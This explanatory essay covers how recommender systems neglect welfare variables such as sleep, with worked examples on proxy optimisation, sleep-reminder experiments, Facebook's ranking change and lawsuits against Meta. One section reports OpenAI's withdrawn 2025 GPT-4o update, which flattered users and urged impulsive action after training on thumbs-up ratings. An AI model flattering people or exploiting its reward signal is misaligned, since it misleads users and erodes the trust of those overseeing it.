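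For example, suppose a feed has three positions with visibilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The three most relevant posts, with relevance scores of 10, 9 and 8, all take the reader's side. Two posts from the other side score 7 and 3. Ranking by relevance alone gives 10 + 4.5 + 2 = 16.5. If the other side must have a visibility of at least 0.5, the best list puts its 7-point post second and scores 10 + 3.5 + 2.25 = 15.75, a loss of about 5%. Putting a random post from the other side second would lose about 11% on average. De Pasquale and colleagues make the same general point, that ranking with a diversity constraint can find different viewpoints that still suit the reader, which adding variety at random often fails to do.

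A real feed has too many possible orders to check one by one. The usual shortcut is to solve an easier problem, in which an item can be partly in one position and partly in another. The program then turns the answer into a set of ordinary rankings and picks one at random, with probabilities chosen so that the rankings meet the floor on average.

Designers commonly set such a floor on exposure averaged across all users, which protects the total but not each person. A service could meet a floor of seven hours' average sleep while half of its users slept for nine hours and the other half for five. To protect each person, a service has to set a floor for each person. This requires a model that is accurate for individuals, and most of the survey models that platforms use now are not accurate at that level.

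De Pasquale and colleagues prefer to put fairness into the objective as a soft term and judge it over time, instead of enforcing it at every recommendation. This makes sense for sleep too, because a viewer who stays up late for one film loses little, and a rule that blocked every late-night video would annoy her without helping much.

### Letting people choose the weights

One way to set the weights is to let the people affected choose them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tested this in two experiments in March and July 2025 by re-ranking people's own Twitter (X) feeds according to values they held or chose.

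The researchers started from a list of 19 basic human values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model, GPT-4o, scored how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. Each user had a weight between −1 and 1 for every value. The program multiplied each of a post's scores by the user's weight for that value, then added the results to get the post's total. If a post about a neighbour's fundraiser scores 5 for caring, 2 for reputation and 0 for the other values, it gets 5 − 1 = 4 points for a reader who sets caring to 1 and reputation to −0.5. The program ranked posts from most points to fewest and used X's own order only to break ties.

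The model scored posts about as well as a person did. On 4,562 posts that several people had rated, its scores differed from the average human score by 0.95 points, while a single rater's differed from the average of the others by 1.07. But a post that attacks a value gets 0 for that value, the same score as a post that has nothing to do with it. Giving equality a weight of 1 therefore moves posts that favour it up, but the equality score doesn't distinguish a post against equality from a post about football.

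In the first experiment, 141 American users filled in a questionnaire about their values and then saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts side by side. One used X's order, and the other ranked posts by a single value that the person had rated highly. Users correctly identified which feed contained more of that value 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised about 90% of the feeds ranked by caring, but only 62% of those ranked by freedom of action.

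In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and watched their feed change. They then had to pick out the ranking of new posts that used their weights. Those who had moved one slider succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved several. If a platform offered sliders and then mostly ignored them, users could find it hard to notice, especially those who had moved several.

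The questionnaire would not have been a good substitute for the sliders. Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 values, the average correlation between the weights they chose and their personal values was only 0.39. Someone may value achievement in her own life without wanting to read about other people's promotions.

The experiments measured whether people could recognise a feed in a single session. They didn't measure well-being, or whether people would keep using such a feed for months. Every post came from X's "For You" feed, so the sliders could only reorder posts that an algorithm built around engagement had already selected.

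The values also describe what posts contain, while some neglected variables depend on how long people read. A feed full of caring posts can keep someone up just as late as a feed full of angry ones. Protecting sleep would require a separate term in the objective.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a longer test of rankings designed by researchers rather than users. The test randomly assigned users of Facebook, X and Reddit to one of five alternative algorithms or to a control group, and the paper reports that polarisation can fall without a loss of engagement. A browser extension changed what people saw. Of the 17,095 people who installed it in the summer of 2024, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, so those who remained may have been unusually patient or interested. Lower polarisation is also only one of the things that may contribute to welfare.

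### Recommending only when it will probably help

A weight or a floor compares the available items with each other or with a standard, but neither measures whether the person would be better off with no recommendation. That matters most when following a recommendation takes time or money that the person can't get back, like driving across town to a disappointing restaurant.

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose judging activity recommendations by their *net utility*, the benefit of the activity minus the cost of travelling to it. The cost includes money and time, and they value an hour of travel at half the traveller's hourly wage, or about $14.40 for someone who earns $60,000 a year.

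Suppose this person would get $30 worth of enjoyment from a popular restaurant across town. The drive there and back takes 80 minutes, which she values at $19.20, and she pays $8 for fuel and parking. Her net utility is $2.80. A café nearby would give her only $15 worth of enjoyment, but the drive takes $2.40 worth of her time and almost no fuel, so her net utility is $12.60. A system that ranks by popularity or enjoyment would send her to the restaurant.

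Uğurel and Yabe offer two rules for preventing this:

- *Positive utility probability* allows a recommendation only if the chance that its net utility is at least zero exceeds a threshold.
- *Regret minimisation* allows a recommendation only if its expected net utility is close enough to that of the best alternative.

If the errors in the system's estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10, the restaurant has a 61% chance of being worth the trip and the café has a 90% chance. Both pass a 60% threshold, and the system then ranks them by its usual score, so it still recommends the restaurant. The restaurant falls $9.80 short of the café, so the regret rule would exclude it with a tolerance of $5. Both rules protect people from bad outings, but the regret rule also protects them from mediocre ones that displace better ones.

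If nothing passes, the system stays silent and the person chooses for herself. A stricter rule therefore improves the recommendations that remain but makes them rarer. If *p* is the share of occasions on which the system recommends something, then

average welfare = *p* × (welfare when it recommends) + (1 − *p*) × (welfare when people choose alone)

Suppose people get 3 points of welfare when they choose alone. A lenient system that makes a recommendation 80% of the time, for 5 points each time, gives an average of 4.6. A stricter one that makes a recommendation half the time, for 7 points, gives an average of 5. A very strict one that makes a recommendation 10% of the time, for 8 points, gives an average of 3.5. Uğurel and Yabe prove that, under certain assumptions, a single intermediate level of strictness is best.

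The researchers tested the rules in a computer simulation, because nobody running a real service can observe what would have happened to the same person without its recommendation. They created 250 synthetic travellers, each with a personality, income and set of tastes. For 60 days, the travellers drove to work in a grid-shaped city and then chose something to do afterwards. The recommenders learned from the travellers' feedback for 59 days, and the researchers measured results on the last day, averaged over five runs. The "oracle" in the table is a hypothetical recommender with perfect information about every traveller's tastes.

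| Recommender | Average net utility | Trips with negative net utility | Travellers worse off than with no recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Standard | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Probability rule, threshold 30% | 0.214 | 25.6% | 31.4% |
| Probability rule, threshold 60% | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Regret rule | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Oracle | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

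The standard recommender appears slightly useful on average, but it made almost as many travellers worse off (39.7%) as better off (43.8%). Both rules more than doubled the average net utility. The regret rule closed a little over half of the gap between the standard recommender and the oracle, and cut the share of travellers left worse off by about a fifth. Uğurel and Yabe report these improvements as two thirds and 30% in their text, but their tables give the smaller figures.

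The gain came partly from making fewer suggestions. The standard recommender made no suggestion on 33% of occasions, compared with 45% under the regret rule and 62% under the stricter probability rule. Once the threshold reached 90%, the probability rule blocked every suggestion. A threshold of 30% worked nearly as well as 60%, even though it allows suggestions that are more likely than not to leave the traveller worse off. Most of the benefit seems to come from removing the worst suggestions, which even a lenient rule can do.

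The researchers also tested 35 variations of the simulation, each with a single setting changed. Both rules beat the standard recommender in all but one, in which the system was twice as uncertain about its estimates. In that case the regret rule's average fell to 0.065, below the standard recommender's 0.083, while the lenient probability rule hardly changed. A designer with a poor model would therefore be safer with the probability rule.

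These results don't show that real people would benefit. The synthetic travellers' welfare is defined as benefit minus travel cost, which is also what the rules try to estimate, so the simulation mostly tests whether a recommender can learn a formula that the researchers already know is right. Uğurel and Yabe acknowledge that they haven't checked the travellers' behaviour against data on individuals. They also assume that travel has no value in itself, so their model leaves out the enjoyment of walking that Quercia and colleagues designed their London routes to provide.

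Even so, the idea fits a video service quite well. Watching takes time, and what else the viewer could do with that time depends on the hour. A service could estimate the value of a video to the viewer at 11 p.m. and subtract the estimated value of the sleep it displaces. If no video had a positive net value, autoplay would stop. The obstacle is commercial, because the service would lose advertising revenue, whereas a restaurant guide loses little by recommending nothing for an evening.

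### Sleep reminders that raised late-night use

A separate intervention looks like the easiest option because nobody has to agree on a weight or change the objective. One of China's largest short-video platforms tried an intervention aimed at sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses the results.

The platform asked 28 celebrities to record friendly clips, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it gave these clips a small bonus in the ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The bonus ended for each user as soon as one of the clips appeared in her feed. The rest of the ranking stayed the same and still scored videos by predicted viewing time, likes and shares.

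Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the group with the bonus and 100,000 from the rest. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75% *more* between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. The two groups didn't differ among people who never opened the app at those hours, as one would expect if the reminders caused the increase.

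After the campaign, total use also stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think the reminders gave the recommender new data about users' interests. If the recommender underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it rarely shows her any, so it collects little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign showed her a celebrity at two in the morning. If she watched to the end, the recommender recorded the interest it had missed and adjusted her feed, which then held her attention better.

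Some of the evidence fits this account. After the campaign, the feeds of people in the first group contained relatively more videos about games, anime, sports and celebrities, and fewer about farming, cars and books. The more often a type of content had gone together with celebrity videos before the campaign, the more its share tended to grow. Live broadcasts, which are outside the short-video recommender, gained no viewers. If the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app, live viewing should probably have risen too.

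But nobody observed the recommender changing its estimates, and the feed changed only slightly. During the campaign, celebrity videos went from about 2.03% of recommendations to 2.06%, and gaming videos from 3.92% to 4.07%. It isn't obvious that such small changes could raise late-night viewing by 15%, although Luo and colleagues suggest the recommender may also have got better at choosing videos within each category. They also expected the largest shift towards celebrity videos among people who had previously seen a moderate number of them. Their estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance. Habit could also explain part of the persistence, since someone who stays up late for a week may find it easier to do so the next.

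The experiment didn't measure sleep or well-being. Extra viewing between 1 and 5 a.m. very probably means less sleep for many people, but some viewers may have been on night shifts or awake anyway.

Whatever the exact mechanism, the platform still rewarded the behaviour the campaign was meant to discourage. The four-attribute feed shows why that is a problem. Suppose someone restores diversity and well-being to 5 each, raising the total value to 20. If the feed still maximises A + B, it will lower both again and the total will return to 14.1. De Pasquale and colleagues warn that one-off corrections to recommenders in general may fail in the same way, because the feedback that caused the problem is still operating. On the video platform, the correction may also have given the optimiser better information.

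Better information isn't harmful in itself. If the score had included a penalty for predicted viewing after 1 a.m., the recommender could have used what it learned from the celebrity clips to find videos that people enjoy earlier in the evening, or to identify those that keep them up. The platform didn't try this, so its experiment can't show how well it would have worked.

Some interventions outside the ranking are harder for it to undo. A reminder competes with the next video for the viewer's attention, but if the app stops playing videos automatically at midnight, no ranking can start the next one for her. Such a change also suits a loss that no single video causes, because it affects the whole evening. The recommender could still choose more gripping videos before midnight, so the platform would have to compare people's bedtimes, and keep doing so after the recommender had learned from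 the change.

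## Checking that the model holds under optimisation, and when to stop

Once a service ranks videos by predicted regret or lost sleep, the prediction becomes another proxy, and the system will favour videos that score well on it. Some of these videos will help people, but others will score well only because the model is wrong about them. Tests on old data can miss these errors because the old system did not favour many of the videos that trigger them.

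### How much a flawed model can cost

The four-attribute feed from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows how this can happen. Suppose the designer includes revenue (A), engagement quality (B), diversity (C) and community well-being (D) with the correct weights, but the model of D also gives points for something worthless, such as posts that beg people to tag a friend. If E is the amount of this material, the model's score for well-being is D + *g*E, where *g* is how strongly it rewards the worthless posts. E uses the same budget as everything else. (These sums are worked examples and don't come from the paper.)

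The system maximises A + B + C + D + *g*E. It makes A, B, C and D equal, and E *g* times as large as each of them, so the final value is

40 / √(4 + *g*²)

| *g* | A, B, C and D (each) | E | Model's score for D | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 17.7 | 14.1 |

Leaving D out of the objective gives 17.3, so the model does harm once *g* exceeds about 1.15. At *g* = 2, real well-being is lower than it would be without the flaw, but the model's score for well-being is more than three times as high, so someone who watched only the score would think the model was working very well.

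A test on old data might not reveal the flaw. If the old feed contained no posts of this kind, E was always zero, so the model's score matched D perfectly whatever the value of *g*.

A flawed model can still be worth using if its score gets a small weight. If the designer gives the well-being score a weight of 0.2 instead of 1, the total value is 17.9 when *g* is 2 and 18.4 when the model has no flaw. Both totals are higher than the total with D left out.

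### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced a change to its News Feed. Mosseri (2018), the company's head of News Feed, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* that the aim was more connection between people and less "consuming media in isolation". The feed already used the number of reactions, comments and shares to rank posts. Mosseri said it would now also predict which posts people might want to interact with their friends about, and rank those posts higher. Axios reported that Facebook would stop using time spent as a metric of success and focus on engagement such as comments.

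Facebook presented this as putting users' "happiness and health" first, according to Gizmodo, a technology site that covered the company's leaked documents. It was an attempt to add a neglected variable, people's connection with each other, to the objective. But a system can't measure connection directly, and people comment when they quarrel as well as when they catch up with friends.

Wall Street Journal reporters Hagey and Horwitz (2021) write that Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive content was going viral, which gave publishers a reason to produce more of it. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". People shared it 13,000 times and commented 16,000 times, and many of the commenters criticised BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's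 articles on self-care and animals had trouble getting noticed.

Facebook's own staff also warned in internal memos that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content" were "inordinately prevalent among re-shares", according to News Media Alliance's *The Facebook Files Reveal Direct Knowledge of Harmful Policies and Practices*. CBS News reports that internal research found the new models had "unhealthy" side effects, driving users towards misinformation and divisive content.

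Some of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the change. News Media Alliance represents publishers, whose reach Axios expected the change to reduce, and Peretti ran a publisher. We also can't tell from the finding about re-shares how common such material was before 2018. Facebook replied that its ranking changes are not the source of the world's divisions. That may well be true, but the change could still have made the feed angrier.

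The best evidence would come from comparing users who had the new ranking with a *holdout*, a group of similar users whom the company left out of the change. Facebook seems to have had a holdout. Gizmodo's list of leaked documents includes the titles "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout" and "Evaluating MSI Metric Changes with a Comment-Level Survey", where MSI stands for meaningful social interactions.

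### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains such a model partly by having it write responses, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The signals are based on qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

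These ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests, including sets of prepared questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy before launch. OpenAI trusted the positive results and finished releasing the update on 25 April. By 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and the next day OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

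The trial with users was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the company had just added to training. A model that has learned to win approval will probably win it in the trial too. The expert testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent of the reward.

OpenAI's account can't show how much of the problem the ratings caused. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would probably be a better proxy, but it could fail in the same way if people are satisfied for years with a chatbot that flatters them.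 The company's decision to let doubts like those of its expert testers block a launch, even when the numbers look good, is more promising.

### Three checks on a model in use

A *held-out measure* is one the system never learns from. A video service could train its model on whether viewers call a video worth their time, and ask a different sample of viewers the next morning whether they are glad they watched. If the first measure keeps rising and the second doesn't, the system is probably exploiting the model. In the four-attribute example with *g* = 2, an independent survey of well-being would give 3.5 when the model's score was 17.7.

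Whatever falsely raises the optimised measure must not also raise the held-out measure. Clickbait might score just as well on a second question about the same video, asked at the same moment, as it did on the first. The held-out measure also becomes less useful each time the company uses it to choose between versions. If a team tests 100 changes that have no real effect and launches the one with the best held-out result, chance alone will typically make that change look about two and a half standard errors better than it is. A company that runs many tests therefore needs another measure that it saves for rare, final checks.

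A *long-run comparison group* can show whether the model caused a change in people's lives. A service with 100 million users might leave a random 1% of them, a million people, on the old ranking for a year. Even if only 1% of that group answered a survey, the service could usually detect a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations between the group and everyone else. But creators will mostly make videos for the other 99% of users, and some of those videos will reach the comparison group. If the new ranking leads creators to make worse videos, the comparison will underestimate the harm.

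Fresh surveys should cover the items that the system now favours, because a random sample of the catalogue can make a model look far more accurate than it is on those items. Suppose a model predicts what share of viewers will call each video worth their time. It is right about 99% of the catalogue, but for the other 1% it predicts 90% when the truth is 40%. Across the whole catalogue, its predictions are only half a percentage point too high on average. Now suppose the model correctly predicts 90% for another 1% of videos, and the service shows people only videos with that prediction. Half of what they see is then overrated, and on average 65% of viewers call a video worth their time, instead of the predicted 90%.

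Some gap of this kind is normal under the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. A gap that grows every time the company retrains the ranking is more worrying. The company can add the new survey answers to the model's training data, but it has to keep surveying because the system may then exploit a different mistake in the model.

### Metrics that are harder to game

Manheim suggests that designers try to cheat a metric before they adopt it. A video service could ask its own engineers how they would raise predicted satisfaction without pleasing anyone, then test for those methods. He also recommends regular reviews, since a good metric can fail later as people adapt to it. The table applies some of his other proposals to a video service that pays its creators.

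| Proposal | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use several measures | Combine survey answers with viewers' bedtimes | It doesn't help if one trick improves them all |
| Keep the metric secret | Don't tell creators which survey question counts | They may work it out from who gets paid, and secrecy can seem unfair |
| Choose part of it afterwards | Set the weights for creators' bonuses at the end of the month | Feedback comes late, and whoever chooses can play favourites |
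| Randomise it | Draw the weights by lot each month | Good work earns a less reliable reward |
| Add human judgement | Have reviewers watch a sample of the top videos | It takes time, and creators may try to charm the reviewers |
| Set a standard | Pay the same bonus to every video above a satisfaction threshold | People may do just enough to reach it |

Keeping the scoring formula secret can work against people, but it does little against an algorithm that trains on the score, because the algorithm can try things and keep whatever scores well. Randomising the weights has a similar weakness, since over many rounds the algorithm can learn to do well on their average. Several measures, human judgement and fixed standards are more useful because they change what the algorithm gains by optimising further.

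Using several measures also reduces the incentive to neglect what the objective would otherwise leave out. If a school is scored only on reading and arithmetic, it has an incentive to cut art classes. Manheim argues that even a crude measure of time spent in those classes would weaken that incentive.

Standards can backfire, though. He gives the example of limits on airline crews' working hours. Airlines began to treat the limit as a target and to schedule crews as close to it as possible, so some crews may now work longer than before. He thinks that in some cases the best choice is not to use a metric at all.

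### Changing the target along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose updating the proxy regularly instead of trying to get it right once. They decide what the proxy should contain using each attribute's sensitivity, the value gained per unit of budget. In the four-attribute feed, a small increase in an attribute at level *s* uses 2*s* units of budget per unit of value, so its sensitivity is 1/(2*s*), which is highest for the attributes at the lowest levels.

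In one version, the designer builds the proxy from as many of the most sensitive attributes as it can hold, lets the system optimise it briefly, and then recalculates the sensitivities. Suppose the proxy can hold two attributes and the feed's four attributes, A, B, C and D, start at (1, 1, 7, 7). A and B have a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with about 0.07 for C and D, so the proxy is A + B. When the feed reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), all four have a sensitivity of 0.1 and the designer stops. The total value is then 20, whereas continuing to optimise A + B would have reduced it to 14.1.

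This version can also stop too early. At (3, 3, 3, 8.5), three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, but the proxy can include only two. The system might take budget from the third instead of the plentiful fourth, so improvement is no longer guaranteed beyond this point, where the value is 17.5.

A different version avoids this problem by pairing the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one and holding everything else constant. If the system balances each pair fully before the designer picks the next, the feed improves in three steps:

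| State (A, B, C, D) | Total value |
|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3, 8.5) | 17.5 |
| (6.4, 3, 3, 6.4) | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 3, 6.4) | 19.4 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

The paper proves that this method approaches the best possible state under certain conditions on value and cost. But a real system may not be able to hold everything else constant. The version that uses only the most sensitive attributes doesn't need it to, though it assumes that the system never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react. If the system might destroy a great deal of something for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only way to guarantee that it does no harm is to switch it off immediately.

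Neth objects that both calculations need the measurements that are missing. To compare the sensitivity of sleep with that of entertainment, a video service would have to know how much each viewer would gain from a little more of either. He points out that someone who can measure every attribute has little reason to use a proxy.

This is a serious objection to following the method exactly, but it matters less for a designer who only wants to know roughly what is in short supply. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the sensitivities differ by a factor of seven, so even a poor survey might put them in the right order. The service could also measure sleep in a few thousand volunteers every few months, which is far easier than measuring it for every viewer and every video.

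### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's own suggestion, which he calls *chill optimization*, requires less information. The designer builds the best proxy she can and starts optimising. She only needs to know whether things are getting better or worse, not how good they are. When things start to get worse, she stops and tries to build a better proxy. Neth admits that this might never improve on the starting point, because things could get worse immediately, and that it probably won't find the best possible state.

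Timing matters a great deal. Suppose optimising an earlier proxy, A + B, has left the feed at (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), worth 14.1. The designer then adds C and a very flawed model of D, with *g* = 3. The table shows the system moving towards the new proxy's maximum in six equal steps.

| Step | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 20.3 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 15.4 |
| 3 | 30.1 | 15.1 |
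| 4 | 33.4 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 35.4 | 12.9 |
| 6 | 36.1 | 11.1 |

If the designer notices the first fall at once, she stops at step 3, where people are still better off than at the start. If she finds out two steps late, the system has already reached step 5, and people are worse off than if she had never begun. She can avoid this by waiting after each step until the results come in. But if an effect takes six months to show up in a survey, six steps take three years, and a company may not want to wait that long.

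The first fall is also only about 2%, so a small survey could easily miss it. Designers who react to every apparent dip will sometimes stop while things are still improving, but waiting for overwhelming evidence will often mean stopping too late.

Neth adds that even a clear fall can have another cause. Viewers might sleep less because of a heatwave or an election, and optimising a good proxy might be helping while something unrelated does more harm. A comparison group largely solves this problem for a video service, since a heatwave affects both groups. A road department usually has no such group and can't easily undo a step.

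Even after a service freezes its ranking, creators can keep learning what it rewards and adjusting to it, so the company has to keep checking the held-out measure.

### Why a weak optimiser can do better

The result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a limited optimiser can gain from a crude proxy, which the paper calls *Goldilocks' Law*, is a theoretical reason to limit how hard a system optimises. The limited optimiser in the proof chooses at random from the options that look best in advance, but favours those with higher proxy scores. The chance of choosing each option is proportional to

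e^(*λ* × proxy score)

where *λ* measures the optimisation pressure. At *λ* = 0 the choice is completely random, and as *λ* grows the system comes closer to always picking the highest score.

For example, suppose a service has 1,000 possible ranking rules that look equally promising in advance:

- 500 good rules have a true value of 0.8 and a proxy score of 1.
- 499 mediocre rules have a true value of 0.4 and a proxy score of 0.
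- One terrible rule has a true value of −1 and a proxy score of 3.

A random choice is worth about 0.60 on average. With *λ* = 1 the average rises to 0.67, because the system picks good rules more often. With *λ* = 2 it is back to 0.60, and with *λ* = 3 it drops to 0.01. If the system always picks the rule with the highest score, the value is −1.

The proof assumes a finite number of options and outcomes. It also requires some chance that options that look equally good in advance differ in value, since otherwise there would be nothing to gain by choosing between them. It shows only that some proxy, at some level of pressure, beats the status quo, not that most crude proxies do, and it doesn't explain how to find the right pressure.

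The paper's warning about unlimited optimisers depends on stronger assumptions. The paper calculates how many bits of information a proxy must carry, at minimum, about the true goal for a highly capable system to be safe. The minimum is about 2.3 million bits under one plausible set of numbers, in which the system can bring about any particular outcome in at most one in a million of the situations it might face. A yes-or-no survey answer carries at most one bit, so collecting that much information would take at least 2.3 million answers.

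But this calculation assumes that knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good any other is. That is clearly false on a video service, where survey models work by predicting that similar viewers will like similar videos. The paper also considers outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and argues that the minimum would probably still be huge for a system with a vast range of strategies. A program that only ranks existing videos has a much narrower range, so the result is weaker evidence about video feeds than about general-purpose AI.

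A designer can still use the idea by starting with light pressure, raising it gradually and checking a held-out measure at each level. She shouldn't check only the average. In the example of 1,000 rules, moving from a random choice to *λ* = 1 improves the average but also makes the system about ten times as likely to pick the terrible rule.

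## Who has reason to use the model, and who decides what it measures

A company can have an accurate model of how much sleep people lose to its feed and still leave the model out of its ranking system because using it would reduce revenue. Variables may therefore be neglected because the system's owner gains nothing by including them, rather than because they are hard to measure. If so, better measurement alone will change little.

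In 2023, 42 American attorneys general took this argument to court in legal action against Meta. Virginia's attorney general claimed that the company makes money from prolonged attention and designed addictive features to get more of it, according to The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023). Meta denies the states' allegations. When the case came to trial in August 2026, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta insider, testified that internal studies found young users having harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted, as NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports. If he is right, Meta was already measuring some of the harm that behaviour metrics leave out.

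The two explanations predict different reactions to a new measurement. Google halved the advertising on its mobile search pages after it learned that people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads, so ignorance seems to have been the obstacle there. But that habit affected Google's own future revenue, and a video service that learns how much sleep its viewers lose may have no financial reason to act.

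### When treating users well pays

Revenue and welfare coincide when people who regret the time they spend on a service leave it. Suppose each viewer of a video service brings in $60 of advertising revenue a year, and one viewer in five leaves each year. The average viewer then stays for five years and brings in $300. The service has a model that identifies late-night videos people will regret watching. Hiding them would cut viewing by 10% and reduce revenue per viewer to $54 a year.

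| Viewers who leave each year after the change | Average stay | Total revenue per viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as before | 5 years | $270 |
| 18% | 5.6 years | $300 |
| 15% | 6.7 years | $360 |

The change is profitable only if it cuts departures by a larger proportion than it cuts yearly revenue. In practice, the cut in departures has to be somewhat larger still, because money in six years is worth less to a company than money today. Even if the model were equally accurate and viewers slept equally well in all three rows, the company would have a commercial reason to use the model only in the last.

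The company's incentive also depends on how it charges. A film service that shows adverts earns more for each extra hour someone watches. If it instead charges a fixed monthly fee and shows no adverts, it earns nothing extra when a subscriber watches until two in the morning, so it loses little by letting her stop.

Habit is one reason for departures to stay at 20%, since a person who opens an app without really deciding to may keep doing so for years. Another is that the app can harm others who have no account to cancel, such as a partner kept awake by someone else's phone or a school that hires more counsellors. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) quotes a ruling by the New Mexico judge Bryan Biedscheid, who compared the effects of Meta's platforms on children to factory pollution because they spread to families, schools and hospitals.

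People may also stay on a platform only because everyone else does.

### Users who would pay for an app to disappear

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested for this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money each student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept their accounts. They then asked what it would be worth to each student if the others at the same college also deactivated their accounts. The students had a financial incentive to answer truthfully.

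| Average answer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needed to leave while others stayed | $59 | $47 |
| What a user would pay for everyone to leave, herself included | $28 | $10 |
| What a non-user would pay for the others to leave | $67 | $39 |

The researchers estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed.

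The first two rows are consistent because they compare different situations. If the present, in which everyone uses TikTok, has a value of zero, then for the average user leaving alone is worth −$59 and everyone leaving together is worth +$28. Being the only person without TikTok is therefore $87 worse than living in a college where nobody has it. Most of the $59 benefit that the average user seems to get from the app is relief from being left out, a problem the app itself creates.

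Economists usually value an app like TikTok by asking each user separately how much money she would accept to give it up. An economist who did this would conclude that TikTok makes students much better off. The company's own data would support that conclusion, since these users stay and keep watching. A student can enjoy every video and still wish that nobody at her college had the app, so a survey about individual videos probably wouldn't reveal this trap either.

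The dollar figures are less certain than the general pattern. College students care a great deal about what their friends are doing, and older users may feel less trapped. Four weeks is too short for people to rebuild their social lives around something else. A student might also give a high figure for a collective ban to express disapproval of social media. And the experiment covered one platform at a time, so the answers apply to a college that has lost TikTok but still has Instagram.

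Companies can be stuck in a similar way. If one app stops playing videos at midnight, some of its users will open another, so the company loses revenue and its users get little extra sleep. Each company might accept a limit that applied to all of them but refuse to adopt it alone.

### What American courts have ordered

A government can change the incentive by making harm expensive, or it can replace the metric, as California's SB 743 did for road projects. American courts have so far done much more to make harm expensive than to replace metrics.

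In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June. Meta appealed in July, and KIRO 7's *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict* reports that YouTube followed within a week. The verdict gives both companies reason to fear the thousands of similar cases, but it doesn't require them to change how they rank content.

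In March 2026 a jury in New Mexico's case against Meta ordered the company to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe its platforms were for young users. In the second stage of the case, in August, Judge Biedscheid ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers public health or safety. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to follow a five-year decree that includes monthly limits on teenagers' use and restrictions on notifications. Meta said it would appeal.

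Biedscheid accepted that Meta's algorithms were addictive but didn't order the company to change them. According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), he repeatedly cited two legal obstacles: the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what their users publish. He gave the same reasons for not ordering changes to autoplay and infinite scroll.

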